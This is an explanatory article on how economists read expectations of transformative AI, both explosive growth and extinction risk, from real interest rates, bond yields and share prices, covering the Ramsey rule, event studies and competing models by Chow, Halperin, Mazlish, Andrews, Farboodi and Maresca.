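# Expectations of transformative AI in interest rates, share prices and firm values

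## How prices can carry beliefs about the future

The price of a bond or share depends on what buyers expect to happen, so economists use financial prices to infer what investors expect of things such as inflation and company profits. Since 2023, a small literature has applied the same idea to artificial intelligence. If investors expected AI to multiply the rate of economic growth or to endanger humanity, that expectation should affect interest rates and share prices.

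In a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin recalled that the question grew out of arguments with friends in San Francisco who expected AI to soon bring either enormous prosperity or human extinction. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing that either prospect would raise long-term interest rates, which were low at the time. They turned it into an academic paper that November, and by 2026 economists at several universities were testing, extending and disputing the argument.

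### What counts as transformative AI

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, take the term "transformative AI" from Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 for AI that changes the human trajectory at least as profoundly as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That definition is too loose to model, so they split it into aligned transformative AI, which makes world GDP grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction.

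The 30% mark, roughly ten times the recent growth rate of the world economy, comes from Tom Davidson's earlier work on "explosive growth". An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in under three years and is nearly fourteen times its original size after ten. Chow and his co-authors treat the 30% mark as a rough approximation because such growth has never happened.

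Elsewhere in AI safety, "aligned" describes a system whose goals match human values. The asset-pricing papers use the word for an outcome, and many possibilities fall between the two outcomes they consider. AI that raised US growth to 5% a year would fit neither, even though that growth would exceed the boom of the late 1990s and Halperin told the Mercatus Center that he would find it astounding. AI that took power away from people but left them alive would also fit neither.

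*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI less strictly, as AI with a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. The difference matters when comparing results, because an investor can take the possibility of such an impact seriously while dismissing 30% growth altogether.

### Bonds, yields and the real interest rate

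A bond is a promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. The simplest kind, a zero-coupon bond, makes one payment at the end. Suppose such a bond promises 100 units of purchasing power in 30 years, meaning enough money to buy then what 100 dollars buys today. Its yield is the annual return that a buyer earns by holding it to the end. At a yield *y*, the price today is

price = 100 / (1 + *y*)³⁰

The bond costs about 55 at a yield of 2% and about 23 at a yield of 5%. Each price is a present value, which is what a future payment is worth now, given the return the buyer requires in the meantime. Price and yield can each be calculated from the other, and they always move in opposite directions. Economists usually give changes in yields in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point, so a rise from 2% to 5% is 300 basis points.

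A given change in yield moves a bond's price more when the payout is further away. The same rise from 2% to 5% cuts the price of a ten-year bond from 82 to 61, a loss of a quarter, while the 30-year bond loses more than half its value. Maturity also determines which beliefs a bond's price can reflect. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2050, and to change little before then, has no particular reason to revalue a bond that pays out in 2036. The AI literature therefore mostly uses long-term yields.

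Most bonds promise payments in currency, so their yields are nominal, meaning they include compensation for the inflation that lenders expect. The real interest rate is the nominal yield minus expected inflation. If a nominal bond yields 4.5% and investors expect inflation of 2.5%, the real rate is about 2%. Nobody observes expected inflation directly, so researchers who start from nominal yields have to estimate it. Chow and colleagues consider this so difficult that we can learn little from most of the resulting papers.

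Bonds that adjust for inflation avoid the problem. In the United States these are Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, which the government sells with terms of 5, 10 or 30 years. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the principal (the sum on which the bond pays interest) follows the Consumer Price Index. If prices rise by 10%, a principal of 1,000 dollars becomes 1,100, and the fixed interest rate applies to the larger sum. At maturity the holder receives the adjusted principal or the original one, whichever is greater. The yield on TIPS is a real yield because the inflation adjustment comes on top of it.

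Real yields can also fall below zero. At −1%, the bond in the example would cost about 135, and its buyer would accept a guaranteed loss of purchasing power in exchange for safety. TIPS yields are an imperfect measure because they include some compensation for risk and for the difficulty of selling the bonds quickly, and because the US record goes back only to the late 1990s.

### Shares and the discount factor

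A share's owner receives no fixed payment, only whatever dividends the company pays out of its profits. In basic theory, the share is worth the expected value of those dividends, with distant ones counting for less. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013) explains this in its account of that year's economics prize, which went to Eugene Fama, Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller.

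In the simplest case, investors expect a company to earn and pay out 5 a year forever and discount at 5% a year, so the share is worth 5 / 0.05, or 100. If news then doubles expected profits to 10 and the discount rate to 10%, the share is still worth 100, and someone watching only the price would miss the change. A safe bond avoids this ambiguity because its payments are fixed and only the discount rate can change. Andrews and Farboodi study government bonds for this reason.

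A single discount rate is shorthand for something more detailed. Investors do not value money equally in all circumstances. An extra unit of consumption matters less to people who already have plenty than to people who are short. The discount factor captures this: it is what one unit of consumption at a future date, in a given state of the world, is worth to investors today. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the technical companion to the popular account, gives the general formula. In words, the price of any asset is the sum, over all possible states of the world, of

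probability of the state × discount factor in that state × what the asset pays in that state

The discount factors are the same for every asset. What differs is the payments.

Suppose the world will be either rich or poor at some future date, with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.4 in the rich state and 0.8 in the poor one. A safe bond that pays 1 in both states costs 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A share that pays 2 in the rich state and nothing in the poor one has the same average payment but costs only 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, because it pays only in the rich state, when extra money is worth less.

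Now suppose investors come to believe the rich state has a 75% probability. The bond's price falls to 0.5, although its payment is as certain as before. Beliefs about AI can therefore affect the price of a government bond that has no connection to any AI company. The Ramsey rule, the standard formula relating the real interest rate to impatience and expected growth, summarizes this reasoning.

Andrews and Farboodi point out that the discount factor should be zero if humanity goes extinct, since investors today place no value on payments that nobody will be there to collect. It should also be zero if abundance lets everyone consume without limit. Both are extreme cases in which an extra unit of future consumption is worth little today.

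### Efficient markets and a weaker claim

Actual prices may not follow such formulas. Fama (1970) stated the efficient market hypothesis as the claim that prices always "fully reflect" available information. In *Eugene Fama*, Cochrane (2013) describes how traders who get a signal that an asset will be worth more in future compete to buy it, pushing the price up until the signal is no longer worth acting on. Any remaining price changes should be unpredictable.

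A market can crash and still be efficient in Fama's sense, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash. Chow and colleagues say that the current price is almost certainly wrong, and that efficiency means only that no one knows whether it should be higher or lower.

Even so, the hypothesis is contentious. Shiller showed in 1981 that share prices swing much more than later dividends can explain. Either investors discount the future more heavily at some times than at others, or they are sometimes too optimistic or too gloomy and better-informed traders lack the means to correct prices. Economists have found it hard to settle which, because testing whether prices reflect information properly requires a model of what the proper price would be. As Fama himself stressed, when the test fails, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong.

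This joint-hypothesis problem affects any inference about AI from prices. If long-term real yields seem too low to be consistent with imminent transformative AI, investors may not expect it, or the model linking such expectations to yields may be wrong, and yields alone are not enough to tell which.

Inferring investors' beliefs from prices, though, requires only that prices aggregate the views of people with money at stake, who may be mistaken. Treating the market's implied view as a good forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, as Chow and colleagues do, requires the stronger assumption that markets are efficient.

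The weaker claim also has limits. An asset price is, very roughly, an average of investors' beliefs weighted by their wealth, so a small group's strong conviction may barely affect it. Long time horizons are another problem. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin gives the example of betting markets on US presidential elections, where candidates with no hope of winning can keep implausibly good odds four years before the vote. Betting against them would eventually make money, but it would tie up the stake for years. A mistaken view about the 2050s could persist in bond prices for the same reason, although a trader who spots it can profit sooner if other investors come to agree before the bond matures.

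However, investors have to form a view of the distant future whenever they buy a share. Halperin puts the average wait for the stock market's payments, weighted by value, at ten or twenty years. Investors therefore have practice with such horizons, though not with events as large as transformative AI.

### Event studies

One of two ways to look for a belief in a price is to examine the price's level. But the level of a long-term real yield depends on many things, including central bank policy, the age of the population, government borrowing and demand for safe assets. Halperin estimated in March 2026 that long-term interest rates had risen by three to four percentage points since the depths of the pandemic. His theory predicts a rise if investors are coming to expect transformative AI, but he attributed this one mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. The effect of AI expectations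 would have to be very large to stand out against movements like that.

The other way is an event study. A researcher collects the dates on which a certain kind of news arrived, measures how prices moved in a short window around each one, and compares those movements with what would have been normal. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, explains that the method relies on markets being rational, so that an event's effects show up in prices immediately.

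When companies announce higher dividends, for example, their share prices jump on average and then show no clear trend. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reproduces a chart of this from work by Paul Asquith and David Mullins. It averages share returns over a large number of announcements, from twelve days before to twelve days after, with the normal reward for risk subtracted. Investors absorbed the news almost at once, and the size of the jump measures how much they revised their valuation of the shares.

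Andrews and Farboodi apply the same logic to bonds and AI. A bond's price just before a piece of AI news reflects what investors already know, and its price just afterwards reflects the same knowledge plus the news. The age of the population barely changes in between, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving approximately the revision in the expected discount factor. Other news, such as an inflation report, will also arrive in that interval, but averaging over many dates removes its effect, provided that it does not systematically coincide with the AI news.

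An AI model's release moves prices only if it surprises investors. If they already expect an impressive model, its release should leave prices unchanged, and a capable model that falls short of expectations counts as bad news. Information can also leak before the official release date. Outside testers had access to several models before the public did, so some of the price movement may come early. A researcher can start the study's event window earlier to capture this movement, but the window will then include more unrelated news.

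An event study also measures a change in investors' beliefs without showing what they believed before. Yields could move by the same amount if investors had given transformative AI almost no chance and now give it a small one, or if they had thought it likely and now think it slightly more likely. A fall in a safe bond's yield shows that the expected discount factor rose, but not whether investors now expect slower growth, fear extinction less or are more uncertain about the future.

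## Why faster growth and extinction risk should both raise real interest rates

Chow and colleagues use standard economic reasoning to predict that either explosive growth or a risk of extinction would raise long-term real interest rates. Their reasoning starts from a single household that decides how much to consume now and how much to save.

### The household's choice

Suppose a household can buy a one-year bond that pays a real interest rate of *r*. If it gives up one unit of consumption today, it gets 1 + *r* units next year. Its decision to buy depends on how much it values an extra unit of consumption at each date. Economists call this value marginal utility and write it *u*′(*C*), where *C* is the household's consumption. They assume that marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

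The household also gives next year less weight than this year. It is impatient, so it multiplies next year's utility by a factor β slightly below 1. It might not be alive by then, so it multiplies again by its probability of survival, *s*. It does best by saving up to the point where the last unit saved costs exactly as much as it brings:

*u*′(*C* today) = β × *s* × (1 + *r*) × E[*u*′(*C* next year)]

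E stands for the average over the possible outcomes next year, given that the household survives. The equation is called the Euler equation. If the right side were larger than the left, the household would gain by saving more, which would lower its consumption today and raise next year's until the two sides matched.

The equation describes how a household responds to an interest rate. Finding the rate itself requires considering all households together. Chow and colleagues do this in the simplest way, by holding the path of consumption fixed, as if the economy were an orchard with a set harvest each year. If people learn that next year's harvest will be ten times larger, they all want to borrow against it and eat more now. But there is no extra fruit this year and nobody wants to lend, so the interest rate rises until people are content to wait. The rate also rises if people learn that they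 may all be dead next year, because they again want to eat more now.

### The Ramsey rule

To put numbers on this, economists usually write marginal utility as *C* raised to the power −1/σ. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution over time, which measures how readily people shift consumption between dates when the interest rate changes. When σ is 1 (log utility), doubling someone's consumption halves their marginal utility. When σ is 0.5, doubling it cuts marginal utility to a quarter, so people dislike uneven consumption more.

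Suppose consumption grows at a known rate *g* and everyone is sure to survive. Dividing both sides of the Euler equation by today's marginal utility and rearranging gives

1 + *r* = (1 + *g*)^(1/σ) / β

Taking logarithms turns this into the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

Here ρ is −ln β, the household's rate of impatience. The rule is exact if the rates compound continuously and a close approximation if they are small.

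In a rough calculation, Chow and colleagues assume log utility and an impatience of 1% a year. Growth of 1% per person then implies a real interest rate of 2%, not far from the rates in rich countries when they wrote. Growth of 30%, their benchmark for aligned transformative AI, implies a rate of 31%.

The second figure depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. At σ = 2, growth of 30% implies a rate of 16%, while at σ = 0.5 it implies 61%. This uncertainty makes the rule a poor guide to the exact rate during a growth explosion. But even 16% is many times the usual real rate, and under the rule faster growth raises the rate for any positive σ.

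Representing everyone with a single household is crude, so Chow and colleagues check whether the result holds in other models. In one benchmark model, by Iván Werning, people face risks to their own incomes that they cannot insure against. They save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate, but each point of expected growth still adds 1/σ points to it. If these personal risks rise and fall with the economy, the size of the response instead depends on how strongly aggregate income affects the person who most wants to save, because that person's demand for bonds sets the rate. Growth also raises the rate in an overlapping generations model, where people live for two periods and save for old age.

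All these models describe the long run. Over a few years, high rates can instead go with weak growth, because prices and wages take time to adjust. While they adjust, a central bank slows growth if it raises its rate above the level the economy would otherwise settle at. Chow and colleagues therefore apply the theory to long-term rates, where these delays matter less.

They also describe cases in which growth has no effect on the rate, or in which greater uncertainty lowers it. The 2023 draft of their paper had "asset pricing" in its title, which the June 2026 version narrows to *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the 2026 version discusses several of the exceptions in an appendix, including models with short-sighted consumers and with a growing variety of goods. The 2023 draft covered them in its main theoretical section. The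 central prediction is the same in both versions.

### Extinction risk as a form of impatience

In the Euler equation, the survival probability *s* multiplies β, so a household that expects to die behaves exactly like one that is less patient. If the probability of extinction is *m* a year, the Ramsey rule becomes approximately

*r* = ρ + *m* + *g*/σ

A 1% annual risk of extinction adds one percentage point to the real interest rate, whatever the value of σ. In the calculation with log utility and 1% growth, it raises the rate from 2% to 3%.

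Ordinary deaths affect saving less directly than extinction would, because people leave money to their children and others remain to buy the assets. Extinction would remove the heirs and buyers too. In a model with one representative household, the household's death and humanity's extinction are the same event, so Chow and colleagues can use a single probability for both.

In every kind of model that Chow and colleagues consider, a higher risk of death raises the real interest rate. Faster growth raises it only if growth makes an extra unit of consumption less valuable, and in some cases it does not.

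### Doom and bliss

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call extinction "doom" and growth fast enough to end material scarcity "bliss". They show that no asset price can reveal whether investors expect doom or bliss.

Their model contains a date *T*, the arrival of either doom or bliss, after which owning assets makes no difference to anyone's utility. The discount factor for a payment *h* years from now is therefore

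β^*h* × *u*′(*C* in *h* years) / *u*′(*C* today), if *T* has not yet arrived

0, if it has

The formula does not depend on why *T* arrives. Suppose two investors agree on everything except that one assigns a 20% probability to extinction by 2056 and the other assigns a 20% probability to unlimited abundance by then. They will pay the same price for a bond that matures that year. The same goes for shares, since investors use the same discount factors to value every asset.

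Doom and bliss can have the same effect on a bond's price, even though almost everyone would much prefer bliss, because the price depends on the value of one more unit of consumption, while the preference depends on how good each outcome is overall. Andrews and Farboodi adapt their set-up from Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma*, which weighs faster growth against existential risk. That kind of comparison depends on the overall value of each outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk would be acceptable in return for faster growth, and finds that the answer is extremely sensitive to people's aversion to risk. In the standard utility function, risk aversion is 1/σ, so it also determines how strongly interest rates respond to growth. It doesn't affect how a bond's price responds to doom or perfect bliss, because both reduce the payment's value to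 zero.

Prices can still distinguish these extremes from ordinary changes in growth. Suppose two assets pay out on the same future date and are worth 0.50 and 0.40 today. If investors come to believe that doom or bliss has a 20% chance of happening by that date, and nothing else changes, the prices fall to 0.40 and 0.32. Both assets lose a fifth of their value, so the second is still worth 80% of the first. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a change in this ratio must therefore reflect beliefs about worlds in which money still matters.

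The equivalence holds only if wealth stops mattering. Growth of 30% a year would not quite meet that condition, because even after a decade of it people would still value extra consumption a little. The condition fails completely if the owners of the new abundance do not share it, since owning assets would then matter more than ever.

### How far a probability moves a yield

Investors are uncertain about AI, and a small probability of explosive growth has a much smaller effect on yields than one might expect.

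Take log utility and an impatience of 1%, and suppose that consumption per person will grow at 1% a year for 20 years and then at 30% a year for ten. The interest rate is 2% in each of the first 20 years and 31% in each of the last ten. With continuously compounded rates, the yield on a 30-year bond is simply the average of the yearly rates:

(20 × 2% + 10 × 31%) / 30 = 11.7%

A bond that promises 100 units of consumption in year 30 costs about 3 units today, compared with 55 if consumption grows at 1% throughout. Bonds that mature within the first 20 years still yield 2%.

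Now suppose that investors think this growth explosion has a 20% probability and expect ordinary growth otherwise. Averaging the two yields would give 3.9%, but investors average the values of the payment:

0.8 × 54.9 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 44.5

At that price, the bond yields only about 2.7%. The yield is low because a payment cannot be worth less than nothing. No matter how fast growth is in the explosive case, it can eliminate only the fifth of the bond's value that comes from that case.

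This gives a general limit on the effect of AI. Let *p* be the probability that either doom or an explosion of growth arrives by the time a bond matures in *T* years, where *T* now stands for the bond's maturity. The bond's price is then

price = (1 − *p*) × value if neither happens + *p* × value if one does

The second term cannot be negative, so the price is at least 1 − *p* times what it would be without AI. A continuously compounded yield equals −ln(price)/*T* for each unit the bond promises, and a lower limit on the price is therefore an upper limit on the yield:

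yield with AI ≤ yield without AI − ln(1 − *p*)/*T*

For a 30-year bond, a 20% probability can add at most 0.74 percentage points, and a 50% probability at most 2.3 points. Extinction by year 30 adds the maximum because the payment would then be worthless.

| Probability by year 30 | 30-year yield if the risk is explosive growth in years 21–30 | 30-year yield if the risk is extinction |
|---|---|---|
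| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 9.7% |

The last column also shows why extinction risk resembles impatience. A 20% chance of extinction over 30 years averages 0.74% a year and raises the yield by exactly 0.74 percentage points.

Yields rise steeply only when investors assign a high probability to transformative AI. Raising that probability from zero to 10% hardly changes the value of a 30-year bond, while raising it from 50% to 90% more than doubles the yield. Long-term rates could therefore look quite ordinary if investors take the possibility seriously but think it unlikely.

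The limit assumes that the bond makes one inflation-adjusted payment, which is certain to arrive if anyone survives to collect it, and that investors price the bond as a single person with one set of beliefs would. It also assumes that AI changes nothing else, including consumption today and the growth people expect if neither extreme occurs.

That last assumption matters a great deal. If investors became certain that growth would be 2% a year instead of 1% for the next 30 years, log utility implies that the 30-year yield would rise by a full percentage point, more than a 20% chance of extinction could add. Growth of 2% is unremarkable, so confidence in a useful but ordinary technology can raise yields more than a belief that catastrophe is possible but unlikely.

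### Investment demand

The orchard model leaves out investment. In a real economy people can build data centres and power stations, and AI affects how many they want to build.

A firm gains by borrowing to invest as long as the investment earns more than the interest on the loan. If another data centre would earn 8% a year and the firm can borrow at 4%, it will want to build one, and so will its competitors. They keep building until the next data centre would earn no more than the interest. Good news about AI raises the expected return on such projects, so firms want to borrow more at any given interest rate. Unless households are willing to save more, the rate has to rise.

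*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes how economists and central bankers have applied this argument to AI. The *r** in the title is the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Łukasz Rachel's 2025 model of global saving and investment includes an AI productivity boom as one force that could raise it. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar case in a February 2026 speech. He expected firms to invest heavily to take advantage of AI, and said households might save less if they expected higher lifetime wages. He had already raised his own estimate of the natural rate modestly because of higher productivity.

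In 2026, a Reuters columnist cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7.6 trillion dollars in AI capital spending over five years and suggested that this spending might be affecting bond markets more than an oil shock at the time. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in a newspaper column that an AI boom would raise real rates for a considerable time, because it would need a lot of capital and make that capital more productive. He presented this as a challenge to the conventional view that rates fall as societies grow richer, as they had for four decades.

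Some policymakers disagree. Stephen Miran, a former Federal Reserve governor, and Kevin Warsh, the Fed's current chair, argue that AI lowers production costs and expands what the economy can produce, so the central bank could keep real rates lower for some time without causing inflation. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) reported that Barr's view put him at odds with the Trump administration, which had nominated Warsh.

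Much of this disagreement is about timing. If AI raises output before people start spending the gains, there is spare capacity and less pressure on prices. If firms build and households spend in anticipation, demand rises before output. The second case is closer to the household model, in which people respond to expected growth before it arrives.

The Ramsey rule already captures the effect of investment demand through consumption growth, *g*, so adding a separate estimate would count it twice. When people build more data centres, they have less left to consume now and more to consume later, so *g* rises and the Euler equation still holds. The interest rate has to balance the demand for savings, which investment raises, with the supply, which falls when people want to consume early.

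Investment can make rates rise earlier. In the orchard model, a growth explosion in year 21 leaves ten-year yields unchanged. But if firms start building for it now, they compete for today's savings, which can also raise shorter-term rates. Investment also weakens the limit on how much a given probability can add to a yield, because it reduces consumption today and so makes a unit of consumption today more valuable relative to any future payment.

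Investment in AI also makes a rise in rates harder to interpret. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that high interest rates would accompany the approach of either good or bad artificial general intelligence, partly because the world would invest heavily in inputs such as semiconductors and electricity. But companies might invest just as much if they expected AI to be profitable without expecting economic growth of 30% a year, and a fear of extinction would give them no reason to invest at all.

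### A race to own wealth before AI arrives

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) considers a future in which wealth matters more than ever, unlike the bliss scenario, in which it stops mattering. If AI does all the work, the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. People who expect this have a reason to accumulate wealth beforehand, and Maresca finds that their competition for wealth could raise interest rates far above the level that expected growth alone would produce.

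The model begins with identical households that work, save and consume. Each year there is some probability that transformative AI arrives. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI replaces all human labour. Total labour stays the same, but each household now receives income from a share of AI labour that depends on how much capital it owned when AI arrived.

The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's wealth affects its share of AI labour. At λ = 0, everyone gets an equal share, as if the government had given each worker an AI replacement and let them keep its wages. This matches Chow and colleagues' model, except that theirs includes extinction risk. At λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and at λ = 2 it gets about 21% more.

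When λ is positive, an extra unit of capital brings two benefits. It earns the ordinary return, and it also increases the household's share of future AI income. Maresca shows that the second benefit is proportional to

probability that AI arrives next year × λ × present value of future wages

and calls it the strategic premium. It can be very large because the prize includes all future labour income, which makes up 64% of output in the model and grows at 30% a year once AI arrives.

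A household that lends through a bond gives up this premium, because in Maresca's model only capital counts towards a share of AI labour. Lenders therefore demand a higher interest rate as compensation. If bonds paid no more than the ordinary return on capital, everyone would try to borrow without limit to buy capital.

Maresca calculates the rates using two sets of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. One is based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the other on the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose users considered an early arrival more likely than Cotra did. The table gives the resulting real interest rates in the model's first year.

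| Effect of wealth on AI shares | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Proportional (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Stronger (λ = 2) | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| Very strong (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Without competition for shares, expectations of AI raise the 30-year rate but barely affect the one-year rate, as the household model predicts. When households compete, one-year rates reach 10% to 16%, even if shares are only proportional to wealth. Making shares depend more strongly on wealth adds little, and AI's expected arrival date matters more. The one-year rate is much higher under the Metaculus forecasts because a household that falls behind this year is more likely to find the shares already fixed next year.

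People in this model save more when they expect AI, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument relies on their wanting to save less. At first they save around 80% of output. The extra capital lowers its return in production, yet the interest rate on bonds stays high. The Euler equation explains how both can happen. Households that save this much consume very little, so an extra unit of consumption today is extremely valuable to them. If AI arrives next year, the race is over and they can consume far more. They will therefore lend today only at a very high rate.

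This also explains how the 30-year rate can exceed the limit that applied when AI left present consumption unchanged. Under that limit, the yield could rise from about 3% to 12% only if AI had a more than 90% chance of arriving within 30 years.

Because the households are identical, they all save the same amount and end up with equal shares. Each has given up consumption without gaining an advantage over the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they could agree to stop.

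Maresca admits that the savings rates are extreme and thinks that limits on borrowing, differences in beliefs and a more gradual spread of automation would moderate them. The forecasts come from people who follow AI closely, and most households probably do not share them. Households also compete harder because the supply of AI labour is fixed, so one can gain only at another's expense. If people could build more AI workers, as they can with machines, being rich when AI arrives would matter less.

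The treatment of bonds is even more important for the result. If bonds counted as wealth in the same way as capital, a household could lend money without falling behind in the race. Bonds would then not need to pay more than capital, and the surge of saving caused by the race would lower both interest rates and the return on capital. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which households differ from one another and the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth accelerates.

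## Models in which transformative AI leaves interest rates flat or lowers them

The household model links interest rates to growth by assuming that growth makes an extra unit of consumption less valuable to the people who buy bonds. That assumption could fail in several ways. People might fear that AI will leave them poorer even if it makes the economy richer on average. They might care mostly about keeping up with others, or about goods that nobody can buy yet. The gains might go to people who save nearly everything they receive. One could also accept the household model but dispute the evidence, on the grounds that US government bonds are too risky for their yields to measure the safe interest rate.

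### Uncertainty about growth

Suppose a household has log utility, discounts the future at 1% a year and is certain its consumption will grow by 1% over the next year. The real interest rate is then 2%. If news about AI convinces the household that its consumption will instead either rise by 30% or fall by 20%, with equal probability, expected growth increases from 1% to 5%, but the interest rate falls to almost zero.

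In the good case, an extra unit of consumption next year is worth 1/1.3, or 0.77, times what it is worth today. In the bad case it is worth 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much. The average is 1.01, so the household values extra consumption next year slightly more than extra consumption now, even though it expects to be richer. It therefore wants to save more, which economists call precautionary saving, and the interest rate has to fall until it no longer does.

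Chow and colleagues give a formula for the case in which growth is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Here *g* is average growth, measured in logarithms, and Var is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. The rest of the formula is the Ramsey rule. The table applies the formula with an impatience of 1%.

| Average growth | Standard deviation of growth | Real rate if σ = 1 | Real rate if σ = 0.5 |
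|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.5% | −7.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 26.5% | 43.0% |

Growth of 5% lowers the rate only if consumption also becomes much riskier. The formula implies that faster growth reduces the rate when the variance rises by more than 2σ times the increase in growth. With log utility, a standard deviation of about 28% a year would cancel out four extra points of growth, and one of about 76% would cancel out 29 extra points. In peacetime, a rich country's consumption rarely changes by more than a few per cent in a year.

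Less dramatic uncertainty can still lower long-term bond yields if it concerns a growth rate that will persist for decades, because an unlucky household then stays unlucky. If investors' estimate of the permanent growth rate has a standard deviation of three percentage points, then under log utility this uncertainty lowers the ten-year yield by about 0.45 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 1.35.

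The finance economists Wachter and Wachter built a model in which AI raises expected long-term growth to about 7% a year, with substantial risk. They set the elasticity of substitution to 1, so if growth had been 2% before, the Ramsey rule alone would add about five points to the interest rate. But they also set risk aversion to 3, above the value of 1 that log utility implies, and the safe rate rises by only about half a point. Risk can therefore offset most of the effect of fast growth without reversing it.

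However, uncertainty lowers rates only if it includes bad outcomes. Chow and colleagues point out that news that raises future consumption in some cases and reduces it in none must increase the interest rate. Suppose the household thinks growth next year is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The household is very uncertain, but it has no bad outcome to insure against, and the rate is about 15%. The lognormal formula can mislead because a wider bell curve always adds bad outcomes along with good ones.

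Investors who are unsure only about how much good AI will do should therefore still push rates up. The precautionary argument works only if investors fear that AI could make them much poorer. The risk of a catastrophe that left survivors in poverty would give them a reason to save, since a bond that still paid out would be extremely valuable to survivors. The risk of extinction would not, because a household that expects to die has no use for savings.

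### Relative consumption and new goods

Growth would also leave interest rates unchanged if it did not reduce the value of extra consumption. Chow and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people care only about the difference between their own consumption and the average. If AI multiplied everyone's consumption by ten, nobody would move ahead of anyone else. An extra unit of consumption would be worth as much as before, so people would have no new reason to borrow or to save less.

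Chow and colleagues reply that rates would still rise as long as people do not care only about their relative position. How much they would rise depends on how relative and absolute consumption combine. Suppose people compare their consumption with a benchmark of 90% of the average. Someone who consumes the average amount of 100 is 10 above the benchmark. If everyone's consumption rises tenfold, that person is 100 above it. The surplus has grown as fast as consumption, so with the standard utility function the Ramsey rule still applies in full.

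The objection is stronger if status and ordinary usefulness are separate sources of value. If each accounts for half of what an extra unit is worth today, growth can reduce the unit's value by at most half, because it affects only the part that comes from usefulness. This limits the increase in a 30-year yield to about 2.3 percentage points, however fast the economy grows.

People may instead compare their consumption with what they themselves are used to. Chow and colleagues cite work showing that growth still raises the interest rate in that case.

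Extra consumption might also keep its value because new goods become available. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by the economist Philip Trammell, who showed that new goods can keep marginal utility high even as consumption grows without limit. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Halperin repeated Trammell's example of a member of the Mongol Golden Horde, who could do little with extra money except buy another horse. People today can spend extra money on many things that did not exist then. If AI leads to treatments for ageing or other goods that people want badly, they may prefer to save their money until those goods arrive.

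A simple version of the argument shows how much new goods would have to contribute. Suppose people divide their spending equally among all existing goods and tire of each good separately. The value of an extra unit then depends on consumption per good, and the Ramsey rule becomes

*r* = ρ + (*g* − *n*)/σ

where *n* is the growth rate of the number of goods. If variety grows as fast as consumption, growth has no effect on the interest rate. But if consumption grows by 30% a year and variety by 15%, log utility still gives a rate of 16%. To keep the rate at 2%, variety would have to grow by 29% a year, so almost all of the growth would have to consist of new kinds of goods.

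Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that he knew of no definitive work on how much past growth came from new goods and how much from making more of existing ones. He considers the new-goods objection one of the two or three strongest to his argument, and finds it plausible that AI will favour new goods more than earlier technologies did. He still doubts that this effect would outweigh income growth of 30% a year, because people growing rich that quickly could probably afford life extension when it arrived without having saved for it.

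Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* includes a related argument from the economist Nicholas Decker about the quality of goods. Televisions, for example, have become better as well as cheaper. Decker argues that if goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, a dollar will bring more satisfaction in the future than it does now, so people should save more and interest rates should fall.

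This conclusion depends on the balance between two opposing effects of better goods. If everything becomes four times as good, a dollar buys four times as much benefit, but people already have four times as much and value each addition less. In the standard utility function with elasticity σ, the value of an extra dollar is multiplied by 4^(1 − 1/σ). It doubles if σ is 2, stays the same if σ is 1 and falls to a quarter if σ is 0.5. Decker's result therefore requires σ to be above 1, and economists disagree about whether it is.

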